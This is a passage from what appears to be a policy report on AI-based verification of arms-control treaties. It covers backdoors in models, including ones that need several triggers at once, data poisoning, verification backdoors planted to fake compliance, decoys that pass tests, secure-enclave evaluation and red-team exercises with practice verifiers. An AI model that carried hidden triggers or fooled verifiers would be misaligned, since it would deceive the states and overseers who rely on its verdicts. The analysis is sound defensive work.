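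A shared starting model also makes some attacks on joint training easier. Jagielski and colleagues explain that an attacker who can't see a neural network's weights usually can't plan an attack using a copy they train themselves, because two networks trained separately may have completely different weights. Fine-tuning is an exception because both copies start with the same weights.

Larger models may be riskier as well as more capable. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 advanced models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones. They also describe backdoors that need several triggers at once, such as an American style of code together with the name of a particular agency. A test that included only one of these triggers would not reveal the backdoor. A maker could also give the model a general political bias that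 needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy to detect, but it could still matter if a verifier judged one country's declarations slightly more leniently.

If neither state has a model that the other will accept, they could use one released before anybody proposed the treaty. Its maker could not have planted a backdoor with the treaty in mind, which is the same reasoning behind the 1970s processor in the warhead inspection device. The maker might still have planted a backdoor for general use, though, and the model would be less capable than current ones.

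A small network trained from scratch is clearly preferable for sensor readings. Both states can replay the whole training run and inspect every example that isn't secret, and there is no earlier model that could contain a backdoor. A network of this size can assess neutron counts but not whether a laboratory's paperwork makes sense, so the states might have to leave that to human analysts.

### Verification backdoors and shared testing

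Working together also gives each state new ways to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could covertly insert "verification backdoors" while helping to develop a verification method, then use them to fake compliance. They suggest developing the whole system in the open and offering large rewards to people who find flaws.

Publishing components and offering rewards for finding flaws works well for the training code, the random number generator and the program that runs the network, because outsiders can recognise flaws in them. It is much less useful for the finished weights. A reward doesn't make a computationally undetectable backdoor any easier to find, and publishing the weights would help cheats look for decoys that pass the verifier. The states could publish the code and keep the weights to themselves.

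Cooperation can also leak secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that developing verification hardware together may require each side to explain its existing technology. As an example of how to limit this, they point to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, whose resolution the treaty fixed. Two states could similarly agree on the sensors and the precision of the readings before either trains a model.

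Several recent proposals would let states test a model together without showing it to each other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The trial used a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can certify which program it ran. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions, and the enclave ran only code that both had approved. The design hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute. The evaluation took less than two hours.

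The trial used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a public set of questions, so no real secrets were at stake. Beers and Toner say that larger models will require significant engineering but that researchers have already dealt with the fundamental problems. They may be right about a company working with a friendly government. Between rival states, however, the enclave's chip would have to withstand an intelligence service with physical access to it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can.

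An enclave would let a relying state measure a verifier's error rates on secret test items, so the training state couldn't prepare the model for the test. These tests wouldn't reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the relying state would still see only the model's outputs on the inputs it chose.

Scher and Thiergart also imagine an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that two countries would design together to test each other's models and report only the results. They expect the joint design process to convince both countries that the bot has no backdoor for leaking secrets. But the bot is itself a model that both sides have to trust, so this assumes a solution to the problem it is meant to help with. They acknowledge that a model capable enough for this work may not be trustworthy.

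A more modest option is practice: two states could take turns planting a backdoor in a practice verifier while the other looks for it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise similar exercises, in which security companies try to poison advanced AI models. The two states would learn which parts of their arrangement fail before a real treaty depended on it, although neither would be likely to reveal its best methods.

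### Attack channels and arrangements

The table assumes that the states use a joint seed for replay, pooled data and MPC, that the MPC protocol has active security, and that either of two separate verifiers can raise an alarm.

| Arrangement | Edited weights or rigged random numbers | Poisoned examples | Backdoor in an existing starting model | Testing decoys at home | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
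| One state trains, the other replays | Closed | Open if one state supplies the data | Open | Open | The relying state sees all the data |
| Both supply data and replay | Closed | Reduced by audits | Open | Open | Each state sees the other's data |
| MPC | Closed | Open, and hard to audit | Open | Harder if the weights stay split | Low, apart from what the verdicts reveal |
| Federated learning | Open to either state | Open | Open | Open | Updates can reveal data |
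| Training in turns | Open, especially to the last trainer | Open | Open | Open | Low for data, but both states get the weights |
| A third party trains | Closed to both states, open to the third party | Reduced if it audits both shares | Open | Harder if it keeps the weights | The third party sees everything |
| Each state trains its own verifier | Cannot silence the rival's model, but allows false alarms | The same, unless the models share data | Open if both start from the same model | Harder if each state hides its weights | Low, if the devices output only a yes or no |
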